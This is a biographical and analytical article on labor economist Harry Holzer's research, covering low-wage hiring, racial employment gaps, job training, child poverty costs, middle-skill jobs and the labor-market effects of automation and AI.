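# Harry Holzer: career of a labor economist, from low-wage work to automation and AI

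## Harvard, Michigan State and the study of who gets hired, 1978–1998

Harry J. Holzer is an American labor economist who studies the low-wage labor market, where employers hire workers with little education or experience. He holds a chair at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy in Washington, is a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, and was chief economist of the US Department of Labor in 1999. The McCourt School's profile *Harry Holzer* also lists automation among his fields, and he has written about machines and AI since the mid-2010s. His earlier research bears on this newer subject because the effect of a new machine on a worker without a degree depends a good deal on which tasks employers still want people to do and whom they will hire to do them. Holzer had already spent decades collecting evidence on those decisions.

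Holzer earned his first degree in economics at Harvard in 1978 and his doctorate there in 1983. His *Curriculum Vita* lists a 1982 article, published before he finished the doctorate, on unions and the job prospects of white and minority youth. He worked at Michigan State University from 1983 to 2000, as assistant and then associate professor until 1992 and as full professor after that. From 1983 to 1990 he was also a faculty research fellow of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organization that brings together economists from many universities.

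In nearly all his work from these years, Holzer studied why less-educated workers, and Black workers in particular, had great trouble finding and keeping jobs. He asked how much of the trouble came from workers' skills, how they looked for work and the lowest wage they would take, and how much came from employers' choices about where to locate, what to ask of applicants and whether to discriminate. The answer matters for policy because training does little for an applicant whom an employer rejects over race, and a discrimination law does little for one who cannot do the arithmetic the job requires.

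### The Black youth employment crisis

The racial gap in youth employment was fairly new when Holzer began studying it. In 1954, 66.5 percent of nonwhite men aged 18 and 19 had jobs, slightly more than the 61.3 percent of white men that age. By 1981 the white rate had hardly changed, but the nonwhite rate had fallen to 34.5 percent. The wage gap between young Black and white workers had narrowed sharply over the same period, so worsening discrimination alone did not explain the drop in employment well.

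The NBER commissioned a survey that interviewed 2,358 Black men aged 16 to 24 in poor, mostly Black neighborhoods of Boston, Chicago and Philadelphia. It covered subjects that official surveys left out, such as crime, drug use and how the men spent their days. About a quarter of the income the men reported came from crime. Richard Freeman, a Harvard professor who directed the NBER's labor studies, and Holzer summarized a team of economists' analysis of the survey in *The Black Youth Employment Crisis* (1986).

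The team found no single cause. Young men in Boston, which had a stronger economy, were about 10 percentage points more likely to have a job than similar men in Chicago and Philadelphia. Many men lost the jobs they did find because they were often absent. In a small trial in Newark, New Jersey, employers treated Black applicants less courteously than white ones. Freeman and Holzer wrote that if the volume had a theme, it was that young Black men responded strongly to incentives, which meant that better incentives might help.

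Holzer's own chapter dealt with the reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a person will accept a job. Job-search theory gives it a precise role. Let p be the chance of getting an offer in a given month, and F(w) the share of offers that pay less than the reservation wage w. Then

expected months without work = 1 / [p × (1 − F(w))].

A man with a one-in-five chance of a job offer each month can expect to wait ten months for work if he would refuse half of all offers, and five if he would take any offer.

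In *Black Youth Nonemployment*, Holzer (1986) compared young Black and white men using the National Longitudinal Surveys, which interviewed the same people in 1979 and 1980. Among those without jobs, white men wanted an average of $4.59 an hour for the kind of work they were seeking, and Black men wanted $4.47. But the white men had earned $4.75 in their last job, and the Black men only $4.00. So the two groups wanted about the same pay, which for Black men was well above what they had been earning. Black men did not reject all menial work, though. Sixty percent of them said they would wash dishes for $3.50 an hour, compared with 34 percent of the white men.

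Black men's spells without work lasted about 28 percent longer than white men's, and Holzer calculated that wage demands might explain a quarter to a third of the difference. He based this on his estimate that a 10 percent higher reservation wage, the lowest wage a person would accept, was associated with a roughly 6 percent longer spell. He called the result an upper bound, since he had used the highest of his estimates and there would not be enough job offers if every jobless young man lowered his demands at once.

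The mismatch between Black men's wage expectations and their pay looks real, but its role in joblessness is doubtful. Holzer's key regression for Black men included only 129 people. A later study, *Black-White Differences in Reservation Wages and Joblessness*, used answers from the same survey program for 1979 through 1986. It confirmed that Black men asked for more relative to whites, but found no sign that asking for more lengthened their time out of work. Holzer did not treat high reservation wages as a failure of judgment. In *On the Rationality of Black Youth Unemployment*, he found the men's behavior consistent with that of an imaginary job seeker who only wants to maximize income, though he thought some of the model's assumptions fit low-income youth poorly.

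### Race and space

Another possible explanation was the spatial mismatch hypothesis, which holds that Black workers in central cities lose work because suitable jobs have moved to the suburbs, where housing discrimination and high costs keep them from moving.

The 1986 volume contained strong evidence against the idea that young Black men lacked work because they lived far from jobs. The economist David Ellwood compared two Black areas of Chicago, the West Side, which had many factories, and the South Side, which had few. Employment rates for young Black men were nearly the same in both. Along the border between Black and white neighborhoods on the West Side, white youths held most of the jobs nearby. Freeman and Holzer summarized this as "race, not space" and warned cities that tax breaks for firms in poor districts might simply create jobs for white youths from elsewhere.

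Five years later Holzer reviewed the literature for the journal *Urban Studies* and reached the opposite conclusion. He cited that review in *The Low-Wage Labor Market*, a paper he wrote for the US Department of Health and Human Services during the boom of the late 1990s. In that paper he acknowledged that economists had disputed the hypothesis but judged that most of the recent evidence supported it. He noted that Black workers on average lived closer than whites to existing jobs but farther from the places where employment was growing. Inner-city Black workers without cars had more trouble getting suburban work than those with cars, and employers near public transit stops attracted more Black applicants.

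Ellwood's finding does not really contradict this, because he compared neighborhoods inside one city, while most of the later evidence concerns access to the suburbs. His study does rule out the idea that moving jobs closer would be enough. A young man can live across the street from a factory and still not get hired there, and researchers had to ask employers to learn why.

### *What Employers Want*

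Between June 1992 and May 1994, Holzer surveyed some 3,200 employers by telephone, about 800 in each of the Atlanta, Boston, Detroit and Los Angeles metropolitan areas. The survey was part of a larger project on urban inequality that the Ford and Russell Sage foundations funded, and it became the basis of his best-known early book, *What Employers Want* (1996). He described the method and much of the statistical work in a companion paper, *Employer Skill Needs and Labor Market Outcomes by Race and Gender* (1996).

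The calls lasted about 35 minutes, and roughly two-thirds of the eligible firms took part. The central questions were about the last job the firm had filled: what applicants needed to have, what the new worker would do every day, how the firm had found this person, the starting wage, and the worker's race, sex and schooling. Asking about the latest hire was a clever choice because that hire is close to what a job seeker would meet that month, while a firm's whole staff reflects decades of past decisions. Holzer also weighted the sample toward large firms, in proportion to how many people they employ.

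About three-quarters of the jobs did not require a college degree. Even so, most of them asked for a fair amount:

- 70 percent involved dealing with customers every day, in person or by phone.
- 65 percent involved daily arithmetic.
- 61 percent involved reading or writing paragraphs daily.
- 51 percent involved daily use of a computer.

Only 8 percent of these jobs involved none of the four tasks. Employers also required or strongly preferred a high school diploma for 71 percent of the jobs, and wanted experience in that line of work for 61 percent. Jobs open to anyone willing to work had already become scarce by 1994, when computers at work were still notable.

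Employers hired Black applicants, especially Black men, much less often for jobs that involved these tasks. The table shows each group's percentage of the white and Black workers hired into jobs that required no college degree.

| Daily tasks in the job | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 23.7 | 17.8 | 9.3 |
| One | 41.5 | 18.6 | 26.5 | 13.4 |
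| Two | 37.1 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 11.5 |
| Three | 30.0 | 9.4 | 48.7 | 12.0 |
| All four | 25.0 | 5.7 | 59.7 | 9.7 |

White men's share also fell by about half, as women took more of the clerical and sales work, but Black men's share fell by three-quarters. Black women's share stayed about the same, and white women's more than tripled. Most of the decline for Black men remained after Holzer controlled for the firm's industry, size and location, the racial mix of its applicants and the education of the person it hired. If a job involved daily arithmetic, that alone lowered the chance that the new worker was a Black man by 7 to 8 percentage points, when the average chance was about 10 percent.

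This could mean that Black applicants more often lacked the skills, given poor schools and the gaps in test scores that other economists had documented, or that employers assumed they did. Holzer tried to separate the two explanations. He reasoned that if employers were making false assumptions, skill requirements should hurt Black applicants less at firms that could see what a worker could do. The penalty was somewhat smaller at firms with a probation period and at those that hired through personal referrals, but no smaller at firms that tested applicants. He concluded that real skill gaps and discrimination both played a part, which is reasonable, but the samples were too small to show how much each contributed.

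Other results are harder to attribute to skill. Firms with 20 or fewer employees were about 7 points less likely than those with more than 500 to have hired a Black man, and about 13 points less likely to have hired a Black woman. Firms with more Black customers hired more Black workers, even after accounting for who applied. Jobs filled through personal referrals, a very common method, were less likely to go to Black men than jobs filled through public employment offices and community agencies. Holzer later pointed out that large firms and central-city firms seemed to discriminate least but demanded the most skill.

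Holzer acknowledged several limitations of the survey. He knew how many Black people had applied to a firm but not how good the applicants were. "Uses a computer daily" could mean scanning groceries or writing software. Employers may relax their stated requirements when workers are scarce. To judge whether skill needs were rising, he had to rely on employers' memories of the previous five to ten years, which are weak evidence of a trend.

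Few managers will tell a stranger on the telephone that they discriminate. CommonWealth's *employers look for skills but act on stereotypes* describes face-to-face interviews with 365 managers, which followed up a phone survey in the same four areas. Very few managers expressed open bias, but stereotypes often influenced how they talked about the skills of Black and Latino workers. The cleanest test for discrimination is the audit study, in which researchers send out matched Black and white applicants with equal credentials. Those studies generally found that the white applicant got more offers. Unlike an audit, Holzer's method could describe the whole range of jobs on offer and show where Black workers were being hired.

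In *What Employers Want*, Holzer found several barriers to employment, so he called for training in the skills employers had trouble finding, better transport and job placement, stronger enforcement of discrimination law, and publicly supported jobs where there were too few private ones. He also challenged a popular assumption in the welfare debate that people would find steady work if the government simply cut off their benefits.

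### Employers and welfare recipients

The 1996 welfare law imposed work requirements and time limits on poor families, most headed by single mothers, and pushed many people with little schooling or experience into the job market. Holzer adapted his survey to see what happened to them, first in Michigan and then, with Michael Stoll of the University of California, Los Angeles, in Los Angeles, Chicago, Cleveland and Milwaukee. Between July 1998 and June 1999, their interviewers reached about 750 employers in each area, 2,880 in total, with a response rate of about 70 percent.

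Holzer and Stoll (2001) reported better results in *Employers and Welfare Recipients* than critics of the law had feared. Employers were hiring recipients in numbers that seemed large enough to absorb those looking for work. The jobs paid about $7.00 an hour on average, usually for a 40-hour week, and in about two-thirds of them the employer contributed to health insurance. Most employers rated the recipients they had hired as good as or better than other workers in the same job. A quarter to a third of cases involved high turnover or weak performance. The most common complaint was absence, often because of problems with child care or transport.

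Those ratings cover only the people who got hired, which affects the comparison between cities. Recipients in Los Angeles performed best and those in Milwaukee worst. But employers in Milwaukee, which had a very tight labor market and an aggressive state program, hired recipients at a high rate, while employers in Los Angeles hired few. Holzer and Stoll attributed the better ratings in Los Angeles partly to the fact that the more disadvantaged recipients there were not hired.

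Some earlier patterns also reappeared. Employers near transit stops or recipients' neighborhoods hired more welfare recipients. Minority recipients got fewer of the jobs than their share of the welfare rolls would predict. Hiring depended most on how many vacancies a firm had, so much of the demand for recipients would disappear in a recession. Holzer and Stoll urged governments to train recipients while the boom lasted and to plan community service jobs for those who would reach their time limits after it ended.

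## The Labor Department in 1999 and research at Georgetown

Holzer spent 1999 as chief economist of the US Department of Labor, under Secretary Alexis Herman. According to Kleiner, in *Labor Economists Go to Washington*, Robert Reich created the post about six years earlier, when he became Bill Clinton's first labor secretary, because the Treasury and Commerce departments had plenty of economists and his own department needed some to defend its positions. Reich gave the job to Lawrence Katz of Harvard, who had written a paper with Holzer on how wages affect the number of people who apply for a job. The appointment did not need congressional approval.

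A chief economist at the department mostly gives advice. Taylor observed in *Bringing Economics into Policy Discussions* that political appointees tend to know how to get a bill through Congress, but few know much economics, so they talk a lot about tactics and little about what a program would cost or displace. The chief economist's office tried to correct that. It also worked with the National Economic Council, the White House body that coordinated economic policy. On the council's conference calls, economists from several departments could compare notes before new data came out. Much of the work was more mundane. Rodgers, in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, recalled Herman phoning for statistics when she and the president were minutes from a press conference.

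Holzer arrived in the administration's seventh year. In his memoir of the job, *Careful Analysis in the World of "Spin"* (2002), he wrote that the administration had already made many of its decisions, and that its relations with Congress were so sour that few White House priorities would pass. His successes were therefore things the department could largely do itself. He helped develop grants to states for training people who already had jobs, as a response to losses in manufacturing. He helped launch the Youth Opportunities grants, which paid for employment services for young people in poor neighborhoods, and worked on the plan to evaluate them. He also helped the office that polices discrimination by federal contractors collect better data on pay gaps between white men and other workers, and he contributed to reports on job creation and the future of work.

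Holzer had studied similar training grants before. *Are Training Subsidies for Firms Effective?* (1993), which he wrote with Block and other colleagues, used three years of data on Michigan manufacturers that had applied for state grants. Firms that received a grant gave their workers many more hours of training, but this increase happened only once. The drop in their scrap rate, the share of output they had to throw away, lasted longer.

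Economists disagree about whether governments should pay for such training. Levine (2000), in *Employer-Provided Training*, a report for Congress, set out the arguments on both sides. A firm that teaches a skill useful anywhere may lose the worker to a competitor, so firms may train too little. But a firm may also take public money for training it would have done anyway. Congress had spent less than $80 million on grants for such training since 1999, while companies spent at least $42 billion a year on formal training in the mid-1990s. Grants that small could test the idea but could hardly change how American firms trained their workers.

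Holzer lists about as many failures as successes, and all the failures were on measures that needed Congress to act. The administration could not raise the federal minimum wage. Its plan to extend unemployment insurance to more part-time and low-wage workers, which Holzer thought was desperately needed, never reached Congress as a bill. He called it a major disappointment that Congress did not renew the welfare-to-work grants, which helped the most disadvantaged welfare recipients find jobs. His employer surveys had suggested that those recipients would need the most help once the boom ended.

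### Georgetown and Washington

Holzer joined Georgetown as a professor of public policy in the fall of 2000. He was associate dean of its policy school from 2004 to 2006 and interim dean in the fall of 2006, and he has held the John LaFarge Jr. SJ chair since 2016. Georgetown is a short ride from the policy institutes of Washington, and he has usually belonged to several at once. Holzer's curriculum vitae gives these dates for the main ones:

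| Organization | Role |
|---|---|
| Urban Institute | Visiting fellow 2000–2007, institute fellow 2007–2011, affiliated scholar from 2011 |
| IZA, a labor economics institute in Bonn | Research fellow from 2006 |
| Brookings Institution | Nonresident senior fellow, Metropolitan Policy Program 2006–2010 and Economic Studies from 2015 |
| Georgetown Center on Poverty, Inequality and Public Policy | Co-founder and faculty director, 2008–2013 |
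| American Institutes for Research | Institute fellow from 2011; now a former scholar |

He was also a senior adviser to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2015 and 2016. In those years he disagreed with his party's left about the minimum wage. He had worked to raise it in 1999, but he now wrote articles for *Fortune* and *Time* arguing against a minimum of $15 an hour, which he thought could hurt the poorest workers.

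### How low earners get ahead

Holzer's Michigan State surveys covered hiring but could not show what happened to workers afterward. At Georgetown he began working with new Census Bureau records that could. Employers report every worker's pay each quarter for unemployment insurance, and the bureau had linked those reports over time, so researchers could follow nearly everyone with a job in a state from one employer to the next.

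Andersson, Holzer and Lane, in *Moving Up or Moving On* (2005), used these records to follow a group of low earners for nine years and see whether they did better by staying with an employer and rising, or by leaving. Their earlier report from the same project, *Worker Advancement in the Low-Wage Labor Market* (2003), has the clearest numbers. It covered Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas from 1996 to 2001. They counted people as persistent low earners if they were of prime working age, worked regularly and earned no more than $12,000 in each of the first three years. This left out most students and most people having one bad year.

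They then estimated each firm's wage premium, or how much more or less it paid than other firms for similar workers. A bank pays more than a diner partly because it hires people who would earn more anywhere, so the economists accounted for the characteristics of each firm's workers and treated the remaining difference in pay as the premium. Firms with low premiums were disproportionately shops, restaurants and other services. Three-quarters of the low-premium firms had annual turnover of at least 100 percent, meaning that hires and departures in a year added up to at least the size of the staff. Among the persistent low earners, 58.5 percent worked at firms in the bottom quarter for wage premiums and 5.6 percent at firms in the top quarter.

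A little under half of the low earners did better in the next three years, but only 7 percent escaped completely, which meant earning more than $15,000 in every year. People who changed their main employer did better than those who stayed:

| Outcome in 1999–2001 | Changed employer (%) | Stayed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Still low earners | 46.0 | 64.1 |
| Escaped in some years | 44.2 | 32.5 |
| Escaped completely | 9.8 | 3.4 |

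The kind of firm job changers moved to mattered a great deal. Only 14 percent of those who completely escaped low earnings had moved to another low-paying firm, compared with 56 percent of those who remained low earners. White men escaped more often than any other group, partly because they more often got into high-paying firms.

This is good evidence that low earners who get ahead usually do so by moving to a better employer, but weaker evidence that any given low earner would gain by quitting. High-paying firms can be selective and may have hired people with strengths that payroll records do not show. Job changers also risk larger losses, and these years included one of the tightest American labor markets in decades.

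Low earners who had worked for a temp agency later earned about 8 percent more than other low earners who changed jobs, and all of the gain came from moving to better-paying firms. This result has the same weakness, because the agencies may have picked the most capable people. Andersson and colleagues thought such selection was unlikely to explain the whole gain, since they had controlled for some personal characteristics. They concluded that a good go-between could get workers into firms they would not reach alone. They pointed to Portland, Oregon, where welfare officials told recipients not to take the first low-wage job they found and helped them get better ones. Earnings there rose well above those at the other sites in a national evaluation.

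In the book, Andersson and colleagues added that low-wage workers tend to live far from good employers, which fits the later evidence for spatial mismatch. They called for better transport as well as training and job placement. But if the number of good jobs is fixed, placing one worker in a good job may only keep another out.

Holzer studied the supply of good jobs in *Where Are All the Good Jobs Going?* (2011), written with Lane, David Rosenblum and Andersson. They used the same kind of records for twelve states from 1992 to 2003 and concluded that good jobs were not vanishing. But fewer were in manufacturing, more were in fields such as finance and professional services, and the best-paid went to the most educated workers. Workers without much schooling could therefore no longer count on finding a well-paid factory job, and Holzer turned increasingly to training and to middle-skill jobs,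 which require more than high school but less than a four-year degree.

### Criminal records and the hiring of Black workers

In Holzer's survey of the early 1990s, more than 60 percent of employers said they probably or definitely would not hire someone with a criminal record. They were much more open to hiring welfare recipients and people who had been out of work for a year. Yet about half of the employers never checked for a record. Because Black men were far more likely than white men to have been in prison, one might have expected more checking to mean fewer jobs for Black men.

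Holzer, Raphael and Stoll (2006), in *Perceived Criminality, Criminal Background Checks, and the Racial Hiring Practices of Employers*, argued that it could do the reverse. An employer who cannot see records may guess from race, and then reject Black applicants who have never been arrested. Economists call this statistical discrimination. In a simplified version of their model, a record lowers an applicant's value to the employer by b, and the share of people with records is higher among Black applicants by a. Then

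average penalty with checks = b × a

average penalty without checks = b × g,

where g is the employer's guess at a. If employers guess correctly, checks change which Black applicants get hired but not how many. If they exaggerate, so that g is larger than a, checks raise Black hiring overall. The economists thought exaggeration likely, since the imprisonment of young Black men had risen too fast for employers' impressions to settle.

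The survey data appear to support this only before adjusting for other differences between firms. The last person hired was Black at 24 percent of the firms that checked records and 16 percent of those that did not. Firms that checked also had a larger share of Black applicants, 37 percent against 24 percent. Adjusting for location and the racial mix of applicants cut the hiring gap to about 4 points, and it disappeared once the economists controlled for everything else they had measured, including a firm's size and industry.

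Their better evidence comes from comparing employers who were willing to hire ex-offenders with those who were not. If checks help Black applicants by replacing guesses about criminal records based on race, they should help most at firms determined to avoid people with records. Checking was associated with a 10.7-point higher chance that the latest hire was Black at unwilling firms, and a 4.8-point higher chance at willing firms. The difference remained under the full set of controls, though only at the 7 percent level of significance, and it did not remain for Black men alone. With those controls, the estimates for willing firms turned negative, and checks at unwilling firms were associated with only slightly more Black hiring.

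A secondary result is more convincing than the main one. Among firms that did not check criminal records, those averse to ex-offenders were 20 to 24 percentage points less likely than other firms to consider applicants with gaps in their work history. Among firms that did check, the difference was 8 to 13 points. This pattern held under every set of controls. Employers who did not check records seem to have treated a gap in work history as a sign of time in prison, which makes it more plausible that some of them treated race the same way.

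Holzer and colleagues warned that sealing criminal records might hurt more people than it helped. They did not want every record opened either, because databases contain errors and full access would punish people for old, minor offenses.

The question became practical when states and cities began to "ban the box," barring employers from asking about convictions on application forms. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect. At companies that had to remove the box, white applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 percent more afterward. These results support the 2006 argument much more strongly than the 2006 data did, because the researchers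 controlled what the employers saw.

It does not settle what governments should do. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, replied that employers who use race as a stand-in for a criminal record are already breaking civil rights law, and that the problem is this profiling, not the ban.

### Does federal job training work?

The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 governed most federal job training in the years after Holzer's term. It had separate programs for adults, many of them poor and with weak work histories, and for displaced workers, who had permanently lost a job because it or their workplace had disappeared. Holzer, Andersson, Lane, Rosenblum and Jeffrey Smith evaluated both programs in *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?*. Holzer's page on RePEc, an index of economics research, lists the first working paper in 2013 and the journal version in 2024.

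The five economists compared enrollees in two states who got training with those who got only other help, such as job search assistance. This comparison is fairer than one with the general public, because everyone compared had sought help. The economists also linked participants to the Census records to see what kind of firm each person ended up working for.

Disadvantaged adults gained moderately from training. They were more likely to have a job, earned more and worked at somewhat better firms. Displaced workers did not see these gains.

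Caseworkers and participants decided who would train, rather than random assignment, so more motivated people may have been more likely to do it. Adding detailed job and employer histories to the usual state earnings data made no real difference to the economists' estimates. That is somewhat reassuring, although payroll records don't measure motivation.

The poor result for displaced workers matters for Holzer's later career because they are the people a new machine puts out of work. One explanation is that the training was too small for the problem. A worker who has spent twenty years in a steel mill may lose a large part of his pay for good, and Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan pointed out in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005) that making up such a loss in full would take a similarly large investment. In a later proposal for the Hamilton Project, a policy program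 at Brookings, the same three economists argued that the right displaced workers could earn as good a return on long retraining as young people earn on school. They wanted large grants for long courses, with independent counselors to judge who would benefit, because existing programs paid for too little. This is plausible if the right workers are chosen, but the two-state study doesn't show that a longer course would have helped the people in it.

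### The cost of child poverty and Holzer's influence on policy

In 2007 Holzer, Schanzenbach and two other economists estimated the annual cost of child poverty in the United States. Their paper, *The economic costs of childhood poverty in the United States* (2008), used existing studies of how people who grow up poor differ later in earnings, crime and health. They multiplied the average cost of these differences per poor child by the number of children growing up poor. The total was about $500 billion a year, or nearly 4 percent of GDP. Lower earnings accounted for 1.3 percent of GDP, crime for another 1.3 percent and poor health for 1.2 percent.

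The $500 billion figure covers everything that tends to come with a poor childhood, including bad schools and dangerous neighborhoods, because the economists could not separate these from the lack of money. Giving poor families enough cash to cross the poverty line would therefore not necessarily save the country that much each year. The total also depends heavily on which costs are counted. A decade later, *Estimating the Economic Cost of Childhood Poverty in the United States* (2017) put the cost at about $1 trillion, or 5.4 percent of GDP.

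The McCourt School of Public Policy's profile of Holzer calls this research "instrumental" in getting the Biden administration to expand the Child Tax Credit, a payment to families through the tax system. Holzer presented the estimate to the House Ways and Means Committee in January 2007, in testimony that the Center for American Progress published. But that was 14 years before the expansion, and the programs he singled out as having strong evidence behind them were prekindergarten and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes only to people who work.

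The estimate could also reach lawmakers through the National Academies' *A Roadmap to Reducing Child Poverty* (2019), which reviewed research on what child poverty costs the economy. Greg Duncan, one of Holzer's co-authors on the estimate, chaired the committee that wrote the report. The estimate therefore probably had some influence, but the public record doesn't show that it was "instrumental". Many economists and advocates had pressed for a larger credit for years, and the pandemic gave Congress a reason to act.

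The school also credits his research on ex-offenders with contributing to the First Step Act of 2018. That law deals mainly with federal prisons and sentences, while his best-known findings on the subject concern private employers, so the connection is loose at best. The school says, too, that he advised the Obama administration on including employment and training programs in the 2009 stimulus. This claim is easier to believe because it requires only that he gave advice, and by 2009 he had been writing about those programs in Washington for nearly a decade.

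## From middle-skill jobs to automation, 2007–2022

Holzer came to study automation through a question about training. He wanted more workers with little schooling to earn a certificate or a two-year degree, but that made sense only if enough jobs called for that much education. By the mid-2000s, several economists thought such jobs were disappearing, and some observers concluded that public money should go almost entirely to four-year college.

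### The case for middle-skill jobs

Holzer argued the opposite with Robert Lerman, an economist at American University, in *America's Forgotten Middle-Skill Jobs* (2007), which they wrote for a campaign to expand skills training. They counted a job as middle-skill if it required either some college short of a four-year degree or long on-the-job training. To track these jobs over time, they combined clerical, sales, construction, repair, production and transportation work, which together fell from about 55 percent of all jobs in 1986 to 48 percent in 2006. The share of professional and managerial jobs rose from 29 to 35 percent, while the share of low-skill jobs, mostly in services, barely grew. Holzer and Lerman thought this change was too mild to justify talk of an "hourglass economy", with many jobs at the top and bottom and few in between.

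Some middle-skill jobs were doing very well. The number of health technicians rose from about 400,000 to more than a million over those twenty years. After inflation, radiological technicians' pay rose 23 percent between 1997 and 2005, compared with 5 percent for the average American worker.

Holzer and Lerman also used government projections for 2004 to 2014, which showed 55 million job openings. Only 19 million of these would be new jobs. The rest would come from people retiring or changing occupations, so even a shrinking occupation would need recruits. About 45 percent of the openings would be in the middle-skill groups.

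Mishel (2007), of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies workers' pay, interpreted the next set of projections differently. They showed no growth in the share of jobs needing "some college," and he saw no great shortage of educated workers. The two sides hardly disagreed about the numbers, since Holzer and Lerman's table shows jobs needing some college growing by 12.6 percent and all jobs by 12.9 percent. Their count of openings can help a young person choose a course, but it does not show that the country had too few trained workers.

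The claim that nearly half of all jobs were middle-skill is also generous, since it counts every clerical and sales job even though many sales jobs in shops need no training after high school. The decline came entirely from office, production and transportation work, much of which is routine.

In *The Future of Middle-Skill Jobs* (2009), Holzer and Lerman noted that computers replace middle-skill jobs more easily than high-skill jobs, which require abstract reasoning, or low-skill jobs, which require dealing with people. So Holzer was writing about automation well before 2016, though at that point only as one influence on the demand for skills.

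David Autor of MIT made the fuller argument in *The polarization of job opportunities in the US labor market* (2010), and Holzer replied in *Is the Middle of the U.S. Job Market Really Disappearing?*. He agreed that technology and foreign competition were eliminating routine production and clerical jobs. But Autor had ranked occupations partly by what they paid in 1980, and had put technicians in the high-skill group and protective service workers, such as police officers, in the low-skill group. Most jobs in both fields required some training but not a four-year degree, and both fields were growing. Much of the dispute was therefore about how to sort jobs. Holzer was right that the sorting mattered, though clerical jobs were disappearing however they were classified.

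### The two middles

In April 2015 Holzer published *Job market polarization and U.S. worker skills*, a paper for Brookings. Economists were saying that the middle of the job market was shrinking, while employers said they could not fill their middle-skill jobs. Holzer argued that the two groups were talking about different jobs. The "old middle" consisted mainly of construction, production and clerical jobs that required fairly little education. The "new middle" required more training after high school and included jobs in health care, repair and some services. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, gave X-ray technicians, paralegals, chefs and restaurant managers as examples.

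This time Holzer sorted jobs by pay. As Norris (2015), in *Stuck in the middle*, explained, he counted an occupation as middle-wage if it paid between 75 and 150 percent of the median wage in 2000. He repeated the results to Congress a year later in *The Effects of Automation on US Labor Markets and Policy* (2016):

| Share of all jobs (%) | 2000 | 2013 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old middle | 24.3 | 21.0 | −3.3 |
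| New middle | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| Both | 39.1 | 36.6 | −2.5 |

New kinds of middle-skill jobs grew, but they made up for only about a quarter of the loss in the old ones. A laid-off machine operator would also have to go back to school to become an X-ray technician.

The years from 2000 to 2013 also included the housing crash and the Great Recession, and Holzer expected construction to recover. He thought employers had begun asking for four-year degrees because so many graduates were looking for work, and would stop when they had to pay extra for them. Employers' complaints about a shortage of skilled workers are harder to accept at face value. If these workers were scarce, their pay should have been rising, yet no major sector had real wage growth in 2013. But Holzer argued that some firms had good reasons not to train people themselves, since young workers often leave and small firms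 struggle with the cost of setting up a program.

Two years later, Holzer's *Building a New Middle Class in the Knowledge Economy* (2017) used a somewhat different measure and got a more encouraging result. It counted jobs that paid enough for a household working 3,000 hours a year to reach a middle-class income. The middle shrank only from 41 to 39 percent of jobs between 2000 and 2015, and the new middle, which excludes the declining fields of production, construction and clerical work, grew from 26 to 29 percent. In a footnote, Holzer tried 3,600 hours, which adds lower-paid jobs. On that measure, the middle fell from 52 to 46 percent, and the new middle grew only from 28 to 29 percent. The new middle grew on both measures, but the decline in the whole middle was modest only on the first.

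### How automation creates and destroys jobs

If machines had eliminated many of the old middle-skill jobs, they might eliminate the new ones next, and training for those jobs would be wasted. Holzer addressed this concern in a 2017 Brookings essay, *Will robots make job training (and workers) obsolete?*, which set out the standard economic account of automation.

A machine reduces the number of workers needed to make each unit of a product, which lowers its cost. Competition then pushes down the price, and customers buy more. Whether the industry ends up with more workers or fewer depends on two quantities:

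jobs in the industry = workers needed per unit × units sold.

Suppose new machinery lets 60 workers build as many cars as 100 did before. The industry will employ more people only if it sells over two-thirds more cars. Henry Ford's assembly line increased employment this way, because it made the Model T cheap enough for middle-class families to buy their first car. Holzer gives personal computers in the 1980s and 1990s as another example. When lower prices do not bring in enough new buyers, the industry loses jobs, but its customers spend the money they save on other things, and other industries hire.

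The new jobs often go to different people. A machine substitutes for workers whose tasks it takes over, such as assemblers replaced by robots, and complements workers whose output it raises, such as the technicians who maintain those robots. Workers whose tasks are automated face lower pay or lose their jobs, and so may workers whose own tasks are not automated but who now compete with them for work.

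Since about 1980, new technology has mostly complemented more educated workers, raising demand for them and lowering it for less educated ones. Economists call this skill-biased technical change. Holzer told Congress that the real earnings of men with no more than a high school diploma fell by over 10 percent between 1979 and 2012, while earnings rose about 20 percent for workers with bachelor's degrees and 70 percent for those with graduate degrees. He blamed globalization and weaker unions as well as technology. He also thought business owners had gained at the expense of workers in general.

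In principle, workers can respond by getting the education that now pays. Holzer took this idea from the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, who describe a race between education and technology. When employers began to need high school graduates in the early 20th century, the country built free high schools and inequality fell. College has not expanded in the same way. In a book chapter, *Technology and Workforce Readiness*, Holzer wrote that about 20 percent of community college students complete a two-year associate degree. The figure is still only about 35 percent when certificates and bachelor's degrees earned after a transfer are included.

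### From "greatly overblown" to millions of jobs

Holzer testified mainly about automation to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on May 25, 2016. He called past fears of job loss "greatly overblown" and said a century of rapid productivity growth had caused no lasting fall in total employment. He was less sure about robots and AI, whose effects he said would be very hard to predict, and he thought employers might take decades to learn how to use them. In theory, displacement could spread to millions more workers, overwhelm the labor market's ability to adjust, and leave demand for labor weak for years. He saw little sign of this yet outside a few sectors such as manufacturing.

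The 2017 essay stated its conclusion more firmly. If machines were replacing workers quickly, output per worker should have been growing fast and people should have been changing jobs more often. Instead, productivity growth was nearly flat and turnover had fallen. This was good evidence that no wave of automation had arrived by 2017, but not evidence about whether one would come later.

Holzer wanted students to learn both specific trades and general skills such as communication and problem-solving. He argued mainly against the idea that schools should teach only general skills because any specific trade might soon vanish. He noted that employers will often share the cost of training that fits their own needs, but workers usually pay for general skills themselves, often through lower wages. A shift to general training would therefore leave workers with more of the cost and the risk.

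He also had evidence that specific training worked. In sector-based training, a college or other provider works with employers in one industry to prepare people for jobs those employers are trying to fill. Rigorous evaluations found that the best of these programs considerably raised the earnings of disadvantaged workers. Most studies followed people for only two years after training began, but Holzer cited one that found large gains after three years and another after six. Apprentices, who train while working for pay, also earned more, and their gains did not necessarily fade when they left the firm or even the industry.

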